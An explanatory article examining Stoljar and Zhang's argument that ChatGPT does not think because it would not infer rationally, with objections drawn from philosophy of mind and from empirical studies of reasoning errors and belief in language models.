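# Objections to Stoljar and Zhang's argument that ChatGPT does not think

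## What is the argument that ChatGPT does not think?

The argument from rationality is an argument in the philosophy of mind that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, does not think. It comes from Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, philosophers at the Australian National University, who set it out in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* (2024), published in the journal *Inquiry*. They argue that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT, if it did think, would not be rational, because it would not respond correctly to its evidence. If both claims are right, ChatGPT does not think. The paper ends by contrasting this argument with a better-known one from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.

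Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply to the paper and report its argument with page references. The definitions, quotations and concessions below come from their account. They assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious, so the dispute is about movement between thoughts, not about whether ChatGPT has experiences. For example, someone might go from believing that it rained last night to believing that the ground is wet. This step is an inference, and both sides count inferring as a form of thinking.

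### How a language model produces text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, train further to answer users. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, scaled by those weights, and passes a result to the next layer. Training sets the weights automatically.

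ChatGPT receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, adjusts those lists layer by layer based on the surrounding tokens, and then assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Given "New Orleans is in", a prompt used in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A program then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this many times to produce a long answer. The program can pick less likely tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how often it does. This is one reason the same question can get different answers.

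Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the training into two stages. In pretraining, the network processes text from websites, books and articles, along with computer code, often trillions of words. At each point it computes probabilities for the next token. The training program compares these with the actual next token, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Gottlieb and colleagues illustrate the process with a toy model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given "sleep", the model produces "furiously". If it is then trained on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", its weights change until it produces "peacefully" instead.

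After pretraining, a network can continue a text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Engineers therefore train it further, first on sample prompts with suitable responses and then on human judgements of its own output, adjusting its weights to favour the kind of answer people prefer. For example, a model trained on internet forums might well answer a user with "that's a stupid question", and low ratings train it not to. The most advanced models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

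This matters to the argument because the system has only text to learn from in pretraining. No part of the procedure checks a sentence about Paris against the city itself, and a prediction scores well if it matches the next token, whether or not the resulting sentence is true.

### The two premises

The argument runs:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational. (The rationality premise.)
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational. (The non-rationality premise.)
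3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

Suppose ChatGPT thinks. Then it is rational by the rationality premise and not rational by the non-rationality premise. This is a contradiction, so if both premises are true, ChatGPT does not think. With T for "ChatGPT thinks" and R for "ChatGPT is rational", the form is T → R, T → ¬R, therefore ¬T. If T and R are both true, the non-rationality premise is false. If T is true and R is false, the rationality premise is false. T is therefore false whenever both premises are true, which makes the argument valid.

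Anyone who believes that ChatGPT thinks must then reject one of the premises, or show that "rational" changes meaning between them. Stoljar and Zhang's claim is about what would be true of ChatGPT if it reasoned. A lawyer might similarly argue that a suspect was never at the scene by working out what the cameras would have recorded if he had been. Stoljar and Zhang are not claiming that ChatGPT reasons badly, since they believe that it does not reason at all. This makes the premises slightly odd to assess, because one has to imagine that ChatGPT thinks, hold fixed what engineers know about how it works, and ask what sort of thinker it would be.

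### What "rational" means here

Stoljar and Zhang use "rational" in a narrow sense. A subject is rational if and only if it makes correct inferences in most cases. An inference goes from one or more premise beliefs to a conclusion belief, and it is correct if and only if the premise beliefs entail or confirm the conclusion belief.

Premises entail a conclusion if they guarantee that it is true. For example, if Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then Paris has to be in Europe. Confirming a conclusion is weaker, because it only takes good evidence. Rain last night is good evidence that the ground is wet this morning, but doesn't guarantee this, since somebody may have put down a tarpaulin.

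Correctness in this sense is different from truth. Someone who believes that Paris is in Spain and that Spain is in Europe, and concludes that Paris is in Europe, has inferred correctly from a false belief. Someone who believes that Paris is in France because it came up in a dream has reached a true belief by a bad inference. So how often ChatGPT gives the right answer does not settle whether it is rational. It could get every capital city right and still not be rational, if the beliefs behind its answers did not support them.

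The phrase "in most cases" allows for some errors. Research on "heuristics and biases", which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous, has found that people make systematic mistakes when they judge probabilities. Stoljar and Zhang think their premise is consistent with these findings, since a person can make such mistakes and still infer correctly in most cases.

### Why ChatGPT would fail the test

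According to Stoljar and Zhang, the premise beliefs of a thinking ChatGPT would always be about statistical patterns among tokens. Its conclusion beliefs, if its answers are any guide to them, would be about the world. Take the case of Paris. Asked where Paris is, ChatGPT answers that Paris is in France. Suppose that it believes this and that it inferred it from something. The inference would go like this:

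- Premise belief: "France" often follows "Paris is in".
- Conclusion belief: Paris is in France.

The premise belief is about words and how often they occur together, while the conclusion belief is about a city and a country. The premise belief does not entail the conclusion belief, because the word counts would be the same if all the writers had been mistaken or had been writing fiction. It also does not confirm the conclusion belief by itself. A human reader who noticed the pattern could sensibly conclude that Paris is in France, but only with the further belief that people who write about where cities are mostly get it right. That further belief is about people and cities, so ChatGPT does not have it to draw on if its premise beliefs are always about tokens. Trying to infer it from beliefs about tokens would raise the same problem. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that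 ChatGPT's premise beliefs are always about tokens.

A use-mention error confuses a word with the thing it stands for, as when someone concludes that the city of Paris has five letters because the word "Paris" does. Stoljar and Zhang hold that if ChatGPT were thinking, it would make this kind of mistake all the time. Their argument requires the mistake to be that common because, by their definition, even a few thousand bad inferences would not make ChatGPT irrational if most of its other inferences were good. Millière and Buckner summarise the argument similarly, using an example in which the premises are about the probability of the word "bananas" and the conclusions are about bananas.

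Stoljar and Zhang anticipate the reply that ChatGPT's conclusion beliefs are also about tokens. ChatGPT would then infer "'France' will probably come next" from "'France' often follows 'Paris is in'", which is ordinary inductive reasoning and correct by the paper's own definition. They concede this possibility but think it does little to help the defender of ChatGPT, who would have shown only that ChatGPT makes correct inferences about tokens.

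The concession also undermines the premise that ChatGPT is not rational, because something that reasons well about tokens is still reasoning and is therefore rational by the definition. The argument then supports only a narrower conclusion, that ChatGPT does not think *about the world*. Millière and Buckner read the argument this way from the start. In their summary, LLMs cannot think about reality outside language, but it remains possible that they think about words. Stoljar and Zhang's title and abstract state the unrestricted conclusion that ChatGPT does not think. The narrower conclusion would still be striking, since it would mean that ChatGPT has no thoughts about Paris, or about the medicines and contracts that people ask it about.

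### Why a thinker would have to be rational

Stoljar and Zhang defend the rationality premise more briefly. They imagine a supposed thinker who never responds correctly to its evidence, meaning that none of its premise beliefs ever entails or confirms any of its conclusion beliefs. One could describe this individual as a thinker who is "in this egregious sense irrational", or say that it is not a thinker at all. They hold that the second description is better.

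The idea has some appeal. It is much simpler to say that a weathervane has no beliefs than to say that it has beliefs about the price of fish and infers them, badly, from the direction of the wind. According to Stoljar and Zhang's abstract, the link between thought and rationality appears in several forms in the philosophical literature. Gottlieb and colleagues note that Stoljar and Zhang mention the philosopher Elisabeth Camp as another who holds this view.

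They also limit the premise. It is not analytic, meaning that it is not true by virtue of the meanings of its words, as "bachelors are unmarried" is. It is not metaphysically necessary either, so they allow that there could be a thinker who was not rational. And it holds only by and large. In the one part of their published reply that concerns these limits, Gottlieb and colleagues object that they are reasons not to deny the premise, and no reason at all to affirm it. That leaves the imagined thinker to carry the whole case. (They go on to reject the premise outright, on the ground that a bad inference is still an inference.)

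The limits also have a drawback. If an irrational thinker is possible, ChatGPT might be one, and logic alone cannot rule that out. Only the judgement that "no thinker" is the better hypothesis about a system like this could rule it out. The argument is deductive in form, but its conclusion can be no more secure than that judgement.

Another difficulty, which is not part of Gottlieb and colleagues' objection, is that the imagined thinker *never* infers correctly, while the premise requires a thinker to infer correctly *most of the time*. Someone could agree that a creature that makes no correct inferences doesn't think, and still believe that a creature that gets one inference in five right does think, if in a muddled way. The case therefore supports only the weaker claim that if ChatGPT thinks, it makes at least some correct inferences.

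The weaker claim would be enough for Stoljar and Zhang if their use-mention charge is right. If every premise belief is about tokens and every conclusion belief is about the world, ChatGPT would make no correct inferences, and supposing that it thinks would still lead to a contradiction. But the non-rationality premise would then have to hold without exception. A single good inference from one belief about the world to another, say from Paris being in France to Paris being in Europe, would defeat this version of the argument.

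## If people are often irrational, why should irrationality show that ChatGPT does not think?

An obvious reply to the rationality premise is that people reason badly all the time, and nobody concludes from this that people don't think. In the "Linda problem", one of their best-known examples, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the feminist bank teller. That answer has to be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

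Stoljar and Zhang's by-and-large wording rightly allows for human irrationality. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to elicit mistakes, and someone who gets the Linda problem wrong will make hundreds of good inferences the same day, such as inferring from a sour smell that the milk is off. The mistake also differs in kind from the one Stoljar and Zhang attribute to ChatGPT. The person reasons from beliefs about Linda to another belief about her, and gives too much weight to a description that is relevant to the answer. Stoljar and Zhang argue that ChatGPT's premises would always be about tokens, and so about the wrong subject.

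### Do language models make human mistakes?

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) develop the comparison with people at length, in reply to critics who collect ChatGPT's failures and infer that it never understood anything. Stoljar and Zhang's argument is slightly different, but the reply applies to anyone who treats irrationality as a sign that there is no mind. Cappelen and Dever argue that any standard for being a thinker must be one that an eight-year-old meets, and eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and wander off in the middle of a conversation.

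Critics can say that ChatGPT's errors are worse than a child's. When someone asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, ChatGPT 3.5 gave a name, a year and a time of about five hours. Cappelen and Dever reply that an absurd answer counts for less once it can be explained. The question assumes that somebody has walked across, so a system with a strong compulsion to answer would have to invent something.

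Stoljar and Zhang also discuss the puzzle of the farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat that can carry only one of them with him. When they changed the puzzle so that the boat could hold everything, ChatGPT still had the farmer ferry the items one by one. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume that it knew the puzzle, it had him take everything at once. Pupils, who can think, make the same mistake when they answer the question they expected instead of the one they were asked.

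Some errors may remain that no child would make. Cappelen and Dever compare these to the hollow-mask illusion, in which people see the inside of a mask as a face that bulges outwards. This happens because the human visual system assumes that objects bulge outwards, which is usually true. Nobody takes the illusion to show that people can't see. Language models have a different history from ours, so different circumstances might cause them to make errors.

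The comparison would be more convincing if models made the same mistakes as people, and early tests suggested that they mostly didn't. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve tasks from psychology, including the Linda problem, ten times each. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake in 21.7% of its responses, more than any other model, but it gave another kind of wrong answer in about 44%. The figures for GPT-4 were about 4% and 15%. Models often changed their answers when given the same question again, and sometimes they explained the right answer and then gave a wrong one.

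Those models are now several generations old, and a later study found more overlap. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models on 383 logic problems generated from a theory of how people make reasoning errors. For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king while John has his queen, but 60% of people said that it did. According to the theory, they match "king" to the option that mentions a king and drop the other option too early.

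The more capable models were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors were ones people also make (a modest correlation of 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises also made many models commit fewer of these fallacies, as it does with people.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, found that the latest models no longer made the well-known human errors on the classic tests. They suspect that the models recognise famous problems, so they wrote disguised ones. They tested eight models, each with and without written-out reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 textbook probability exercises and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive ones.

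One of the 20 is a disguised version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two animals. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal an animal, and a contestant who wants the car should then switch. In the disguised version the animals are sheep, the contestant wants one particular sheep that only she can recognise, and the host happens to reveal the other one. Now she should stay:

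- If she has picked her sheep, the host is certain to reveal the ordinary one.
- If she has picked the car, he reveals the ordinary one only half the time.
- If she has picked the ordinary sheep, he can't reveal it.

Her door is therefore twice as likely to hide her sheep as the car. Several models told her to switch.

Even when a model makes the same mistake as people, it may do so for different reasons. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that models copy biased behaviour from their training text, even where the text labels it as a bias. If so, psychologists' papers about the Linda problem could make a model more likely to get the problem wrong. Human-like errors would then be rather weak evidence of human-like thinking.

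None of this settles much about the rationality premise, which concerns how many inferences are correct, not whether the errors look human. A system with very strange errors could still be more rational than people are. The tests also score answers, not the beliefs behind them. Cappelen and Dever have a good reply to people who say ChatGPT doesn't think because it says silly things, but Stoljar and Zhang have a different reason for denying that it thinks.

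### How much rationality does a thinker need?

Rationality also comes in degrees. Suppose that three systems each make 100 inferences, and that the first gets none right, the second 30 and the third 70. Only the third is rational by Stoljar and Zhang's definition. But the example they imagine in support of their premise is like the first system, so it gives no reason to deny that the second one thinks.

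It is hard to believe that Thirty doesn't think. For any belief, there are vastly more conclusions it doesn't support than conclusions it does, so something that picked its conclusions at random would get far fewer than 30 out of 100 right. Thirty must be sensitive to its evidence somehow. Whether Thirty passes also depends on which inferences one counts, since the same Thirty might score 70 on an easier set of problems. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about planning. An eight-year-old's success rate will be high for plans to eat a candy bar and can be as low as one likes for harder plans.

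Nil is a safer case for Stoljar and Zhang because it fails whichever problems are chosen. They could therefore rely on the weaker premise instead, which excludes only Nil, as long as the use-mention charge holds for every inference ChatGPT would make about the world.

For this retreat to work, Stoljar and Zhang would need to repair their definition of a correct inference. The number 17 is necessarily prime, so any belief entails that 17 is prime. Under the current definition, ChatGPT would count as reasoning correctly if it inferred this from how often "prime" follows "17 is". The obvious fix is to require that the premises be relevant to the conclusion.

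There is also a proof that language models cannot be perfectly rational, and it is easy to mistake this for a proof that they are like Nil. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, shows that a system which answers by predicting the next word will accept bets that guarantee it a loss. He makes two assumptions: that the system's probabilities for words reflect consistent probabilities for what the words mean, and that it is uncertain enough about the questions. Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that a model spreads its probability over three opinions about them:

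| Opinion | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it answers 30% for A and 40% for B, in line with opinion 1. It also answers 30% for "A or B", because opinions 2 and 3 agree on that figure and together outweigh opinion 1. These answers are inconsistent, since the first two add up to 70%. Suppose a bookmaker trades bets that pay $100 with the model, at the model's own prices. The model buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens, because it must pay out on "A or B" anything it wins on A or on B. A person with the same doubts could average the three opinions by weight, which gives consistent answers of 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or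 B".

One inconsistent set of answers is enough for a loss like this, so Seventy could suffer it too, and people probably do. Goldstein notes that people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that almost no theorist thinks this stops them from having beliefs. So the proof does not show that a language model is mostly wrong.

Goldstein thinks the problem is more serious for models than for people. Psychologists attribute human lapses to particular biases that interfere with a general tendency to choose sensibly, whereas a model's lapses come from the way it produces every answer. But he leaves open how widespread the lapses are, and he grants that the guaranteed loss disappears when the model answers all the questions in one conversation, where it can fit each answer to the earlier ones.

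### Is a bad inference still an inference?

Gottlieb and colleagues wrote their objection to the rationality premise directly against Stoljar and Zhang. They think that even a thoroughly irrational being would be a thinker, and they argue as follows:

1. If someone is being irrational, they are making incorrect inferences.
2. If they are making incorrect inferences, they are making inferences.
3. If they are making inferences, they are thinking.

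It follows that anyone who is being irrational is thinking. Stoljar and Zhang accept steps 1 and 3, so the objection depends on step 2. That step needs defending, because an adjective can cancel the noun it modifies. A fake diamond, for example, is not a diamond. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that "incorrect" doesn't work like this. A maths teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference.

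Stoljar and Zhang get the same result from three very different theories of inference. According to Paul Boghossian, someone who infers takes their premises to support their conclusion. Someone who does this mistakenly is still inferring, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing the stick.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum have a less demanding account of inference, on which a mind infers when it takes a step because of a formal rule built into it, even if the rule is a bad one. For example, a mind could have a rule that takes it from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet" to "it rained". This is a mistake, since somebody may have hosed the ground down.

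Cameron Buckner thinks inferring can be as simple as judging that a situation resembles earlier ones. His example is a group of lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a lioness that attacks when the sand is slightly too shallow to hold the giraffe. She gets kicked in the head because she judged the situation badly, but she still made a judgment.

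All this makes step 2 very plausible, but it doesn't refute the rationality premise. The premise is that if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, while Gottlieb and colleagues claim that if it is irrational, it thinks. Both claims are true if ChatGPT doesn't think and so isn't irrational either. More generally, their conclusion is consistent with the view that all thinkers are mostly right, provided that nothing in the world is mostly wrong in its inferences. A counterexample would have to be a thinker who is mostly wrong, but the pupil and the lioness each make a single mistake against a background of good judgement. The thinker would also have to exist, not merely be possible, because Stoljar and Zhang don't claim that their premise is a necessary truth.

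A defender of the premise can also explain why thinkers who are always wrong are hard to find. According to the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, we can work out what people believe and mean only by assuming that they are mostly reasonable. Suppose a stranger announces that Paris is smaller than a thimble, that he ate it yesterday and that it must therefore be Tuesday. At some point it stops making sense to say that he has odd beliefs about the capital of France. Either he means something else by "Paris" or he isn't expressing beliefs at all. A supposed thinker who was always wrong would be like this on every subject, so a follower of Davidson can say that it makes no inferences, not even bad ones.

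Goldstein points out that philosophers with theories of belief quite different from Davidson's also expect believers to mostly follow the rules of logic. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that beliefs involve sentence-like structures in the head. Their agreement supports the rationality premise better than a single imagined case does.

Not every theory of inference fits with charity, though. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for a mind that has a built-in rule but rarely follows it because something systematically interferes. Such a mind could be wrong most of the time and still be capable of inference. If they are right, charity is a good rule of thumb for interpreting people rather than a condition on having thoughts.

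Charity also creates a difficulty for the other half of the argument, the premise that ChatGPT is not rational. Suppose ChatGPT answers that Paris is in France and then that Paris is in Europe. The charitable interpretation is that it has beliefs about Paris and drew the obvious conclusion. On Stoljar and Zhang's interpretation, it would start from beliefs about tokens and make a use-mention error every time, which is about as uncharitable as an interpretation can be. They could reply that the way the system works rules out the charitable interpretation, but then the non-rationality premise must rest on facts about the system alone.

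An interpreter can also stop looking for reasons. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, ask how impressive models can behave in apparently irrational ways. They compare this with a puzzle social scientists have faced in studying other cultures, about whether it is ever appropriate to regard strange behaviour as irrational. They recommend using the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed in response to judge when behaviour is irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better.

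The river puzzle and the disguised Monty Hall problem suggest how this might work. ChatGPT put everything in the boat once Cappelen and Dever told it to read carefully, so it is useful to describe its earlier answer as a careless mistake. If a model kept recommending the switch in the Monty Hall case however clearly someone explained the rules, it would be more useful to say that the text resembled a famous puzzle and triggered that puzzle's answer. (Buckner might count even this as a crude inference.) A pluralist can accept both descriptions of the same system on different occasions, but Stoljar and Zhang can't, because if ChatGPT does not think, a non-rational explanation has to be the better one for everything it does, including its correct answers.

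## Does ChatGPT fail to respond to evidence, and who would be doing the responding?

Stoljar and Zhang concede that ChatGPT might reason correctly about tokens, much as someone who knows no Finnish could learn from a thousand Finnish newspapers to predict the next letter without knowing what the articles were about.

The concession is a problem for the argument even if ChatGPT also draws conclusions about the world. Suppose that while writing an answer it makes 300 correct inferences about which token comes next and 20 bad ones about Paris. Then most of its inferences are correct, so it is rational by the paper's definition, and the non-rationality premise is false.

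Stoljar and Zhang could restrict both premises to thinking about the world. The rationality premise would then be that anyone who thinks about a subject is mostly rational about it, which is harder to believe. A gambler who is sure that red is due after five blacks is still thinking about roulette. He also makes some correct inferences, such as that a ball that landed on black did not land on red. So here too it is safer to use the weaker premise that anyone who thinks about a subject makes at least some correct inferences about it. With that premise, the argument could show at most that ChatGPT doesn't think about the world, which leaves open whether it thinks about anything else.

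Gottlieb and colleagues also consider only thinking that is about the world, and they assume that an LLM's mental states, if it has any, represent the world. This is a large assumption in this dispute, because if it is true, ChatGPT's premise beliefs could be about Paris, and the use-mention charge would have no basis.

### Do wrong answers show a missing ability?

A system's competence is what it is able to do, and its performance is what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in 1965, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly can still add, and likewise a wrong answer from ChatGPT doesn't show that it can't reason. A right answer isn't proof of reasoning either, because ChatGPT may have memorised it, as a pupil might memorise an answer sheet.

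Two results from late 2026 seem to conflict on whether OpenAI's models respond to evidence. Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof has a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly in a test of factual knowledge, even at its maximum effort setting.

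The proof shows that each line follows from earlier lines, but it doesn't show what any beliefs behind those lines would be about. Formal proofs are also a special case, because their rules refer only to the shapes of the symbols. Someone can use the rules to check a step without knowing what the symbols stand for, so reasoning well about tokens is nearly enough for a proof. The proof is strong evidence against the claim that a thinking model would reason badly about everything, but much weaker evidence that the model has thoughts about Paris.

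The guesses are also inconclusive. A quiz contestant who loses nothing by guessing may name a city without believing it is the answer. And if a wrong answer expresses a belief, the mistake might come from another false belief about the world rather than from confusing words with things.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test that comes closer to the question of what a model's states are about. They took 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was screening patients for chronic kidney disease, and asked each model for 16 responses per case. Some prompts asked how likely the disease was. Others asked for a decision and described the stakes in different ways:

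- Act if the chance of disease is above one in three.
- Treat a missed case as twice as costly as a false alarm.
- Take a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

Someone who wants the best average result would make the same decision in these cases. If the chance of disease is z, the bet gains 2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1 points on average, which is positive when z is above one third.

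Smolin and Wilder then tried to predict some responses to each case from the others, using a single number per case that they interpreted as a degree of belief. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered responses correctly roughly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse. They also often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was described as a bet.

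A belief about the patient would be a simple explanation of this pattern. Beliefs about tokens could explain it too, but ChatGPT would need different ones for different wordings, and they would all have to be consistent with each other. This is a good reason to prefer the first explanation, but it doesn't prove it. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Their test also mainly measures whether responses are consistent with each other, so a consistently deluded doctor could score well.

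### Does ChatGPT only associate?

In their reply to Stoljar and Zhang, Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if LLMs think, they probably do so only by association. In an association, one mental state triggers another without following a rule or giving a reason for it. For example, the word "unscrupulous" makes some people think of lawyers without inferring anything about them. If ChatGPT gets from Paris to France this way, it is arational, meaning that its steps aren't reasoning at all, good or bad. ChatGPT would then think without being rational, so the non-rationality premise would be true but the rationality premise would be false.

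Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that a mental step is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it. Extinction repeatedly presents one half of an associated pair without the other, as when a bell keeps ringing and no food comes. Counterconditioning attaches a new good or bad value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog to stay in the yard. Reasons can't break an association. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may still feel sick at the smell after learning that the cause was poison in that portion.

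They then consider ways of changing what an LLM does. They classify further training on text as extinction, because a model repeatedly trained on "sleep" without "furiously" stops connecting the two words. They classify fine-tuning on human ratings as counterconditioning, because a low rating attaches a negative value to a response. Changing the temperature doesn't act on any particular step. They compare it to using electrodes to make a person think of food whenever that person tries to solve an equation, which would disrupt both reasoning and association.

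These cases show little by themselves, because a teacher's low marks can change how a pupil does long division even though long division is not an association. The test requires that *only* extinction or counterconditioning can change the step, so the argument depends on the fourth way of changing it, chatting.

Suppose a user tells a model that x = 1 goes with y = 3, x = 2 with y = 5 and x = 3 with y = 7, and asks about x = 4. The model can answer 9, apparently because it has picked up the rule y = 2x + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks more like learning than association. But they deny that the model is responding to reasons, because its weights stay fixed during a chat. On their view, someone can respond to a reason only if they believe it, and an LLM's beliefs depend on its weights. If a user writes that Baltimore is not in Texas, the model has been given a good reason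 to stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas, but on this view it can't come to believe that reason during the chat.

This argument's step from fixed weights to no new beliefs is too quick. Gottlieb and colleagues cite David Chalmers for the idea that the weights store beliefs. But in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes standing beliefs, which people keep while asleep, from judgements, which are active at a particular time. He places standing beliefs in a network's weights and judgements in its activations, the numbers that its units produce as it runs. Activations change with every token, so a model could judge that Baltimore is not in Texas, and answer accordingly, with its weights unchanged, just as a person whose memories last ten minutes can follow a five-minute argument. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count judgements as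 thoughts.

The example with x and y also counts against Stoljar and Zhang. If the three values of y are changed to 3, 6 and 9, the answer should be 12. A model that gets both versions right uses the same weights for each, so the difference between its answers must come from how it processes the examples. In each version the examples support the model's answer, as they would if it were responding to evidence.

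Activations can also influence answers much later in a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that the network stores lists of numbers for each token and retrieves information from them when it processes later tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on earlier tokens through 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers. In one experiment, researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it". A state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and helped steer it towards that word. Beckmann and Butlin regard this state as similar to an intention.

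Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's apparent beliefs shift as it reasons. They had two models start reasoning about each case five separate times, and asked for several probabilities after each start. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the starts. But the experiment did not compare sound reasoning with unsound reasoning, so it doesn't show that the models were responding to reasons. The shifts could be priming, as when hearing "bread" makes people think of butter. It would be worth testing whether a bad argument moves a model as easily as an equally suggestive good one, as it should if the model only associates.

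Gottlieb and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, on which a chat changes a model rationally by directing its attention. They reply, following the philosopher Susanna Siegel, that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, as when a prejudiced conclusion makes an employer overlook parts of a CV. To apply this test to a chat, one would already have to know whether LLMs infer, so they think chatting leaves open whether they do. But if so, there isn't much reason to think that LLMs *probably* only associate.

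### Do standards of rationality apply to language models?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that some LLMs are not arational, though they were not replying to Stoljar and Zhang. A toaster is arational because no standard of rationality applies to it, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fail to meet a standard that does apply.

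They think the answer for an LLM depends on its training. Truth is the standard for beliefs, so someone who falsely believes they are a head chef has made a mistake, unlike someone who only imagines being one. Pretraining shapes a network's states to predict text, much of which is false or contradictory, so a false state that predicts well fulfills its function. Fine-tuning for truthful answers can give the states the further function of being true, and then they can be beliefs. A requirement of consistency applies to beliefs because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

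Hofweber and colleagues extend this to degrees of belief. They ask a model whether a claim p is true, and compare its total probability of agreeing, as(p), with its total probability of disagreeing, ds(p):

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model gives 60% to agreeing, 20% to disagreeing and 20% to evasive answers, its degree of belief is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

They borrow an argument from the philosopher James Joyce to show why these degrees should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model believes both p and not-p to degree 0.6. One measure of its inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between each degree and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. This gives 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not p is true. Degrees of 0.5 and 0.5, which obey the laws of probability, give 0.50 in both cases, so the model would be more accurate if it had those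 instead.

This supports ChatGPT's rationality less than it may seem to, for three reasons. First, Hofweber and colleagues only assume for the sake of argument that a model's states represent the world, which Stoljar and Zhang deny. Second, a standard can apply to something that never meets it. Third, Hofweber and colleagues hold that standards for updating beliefs on new evidence do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that can't perceive. If so, ChatGPT responds to evidence neither correctly nor incorrectly, and the non-rationality premise requires only that it not respond correctly.

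Stoljar and Zhang's reason for excluding evidence seems too strict, though. They accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a user who types that her train is late seems to give ChatGPT evidence of that kind.

### Is there more than one thinker?

A model can also produce contradictions even if none of the people who wrote its training text reasoned badly. Suppose three authors write about a football match. Let p be "it rained" and q be "the match is off".

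| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Author B | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Author C | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Each author is consistent. B thinks that it rained but that rain doesn't stop matches, while C thinks that rain would have stopped the match but that it stayed dry. Yet most of the authors accept that it rained, most accept that rain would have stopped the match, and most reject the conclusion that the match was stopped.

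Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson use this kind of case, called a discursive dilemma, to explain why LLMs contradict themselves. According to DebateLab@KIT's summary of their work, *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a model forms its initial judgements by combining the views in its training text, and pretraining doesn't check those judgements against each other. In their experiments, models wrote down their beliefs and what followed from them, and training the models on this text substantially reduced the contradictions.

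Betz and Richardson's explanation suggests an objection to Stoljar and Zhang, though Betz and Richardson do not make it. Perhaps ChatGPT as a whole seems irrational only because it contains several thinkers, each of them rational. Each thinker might be a single conversation, or a character that the model plays. The three authors can't be the thinkers, since they are not inside the network.

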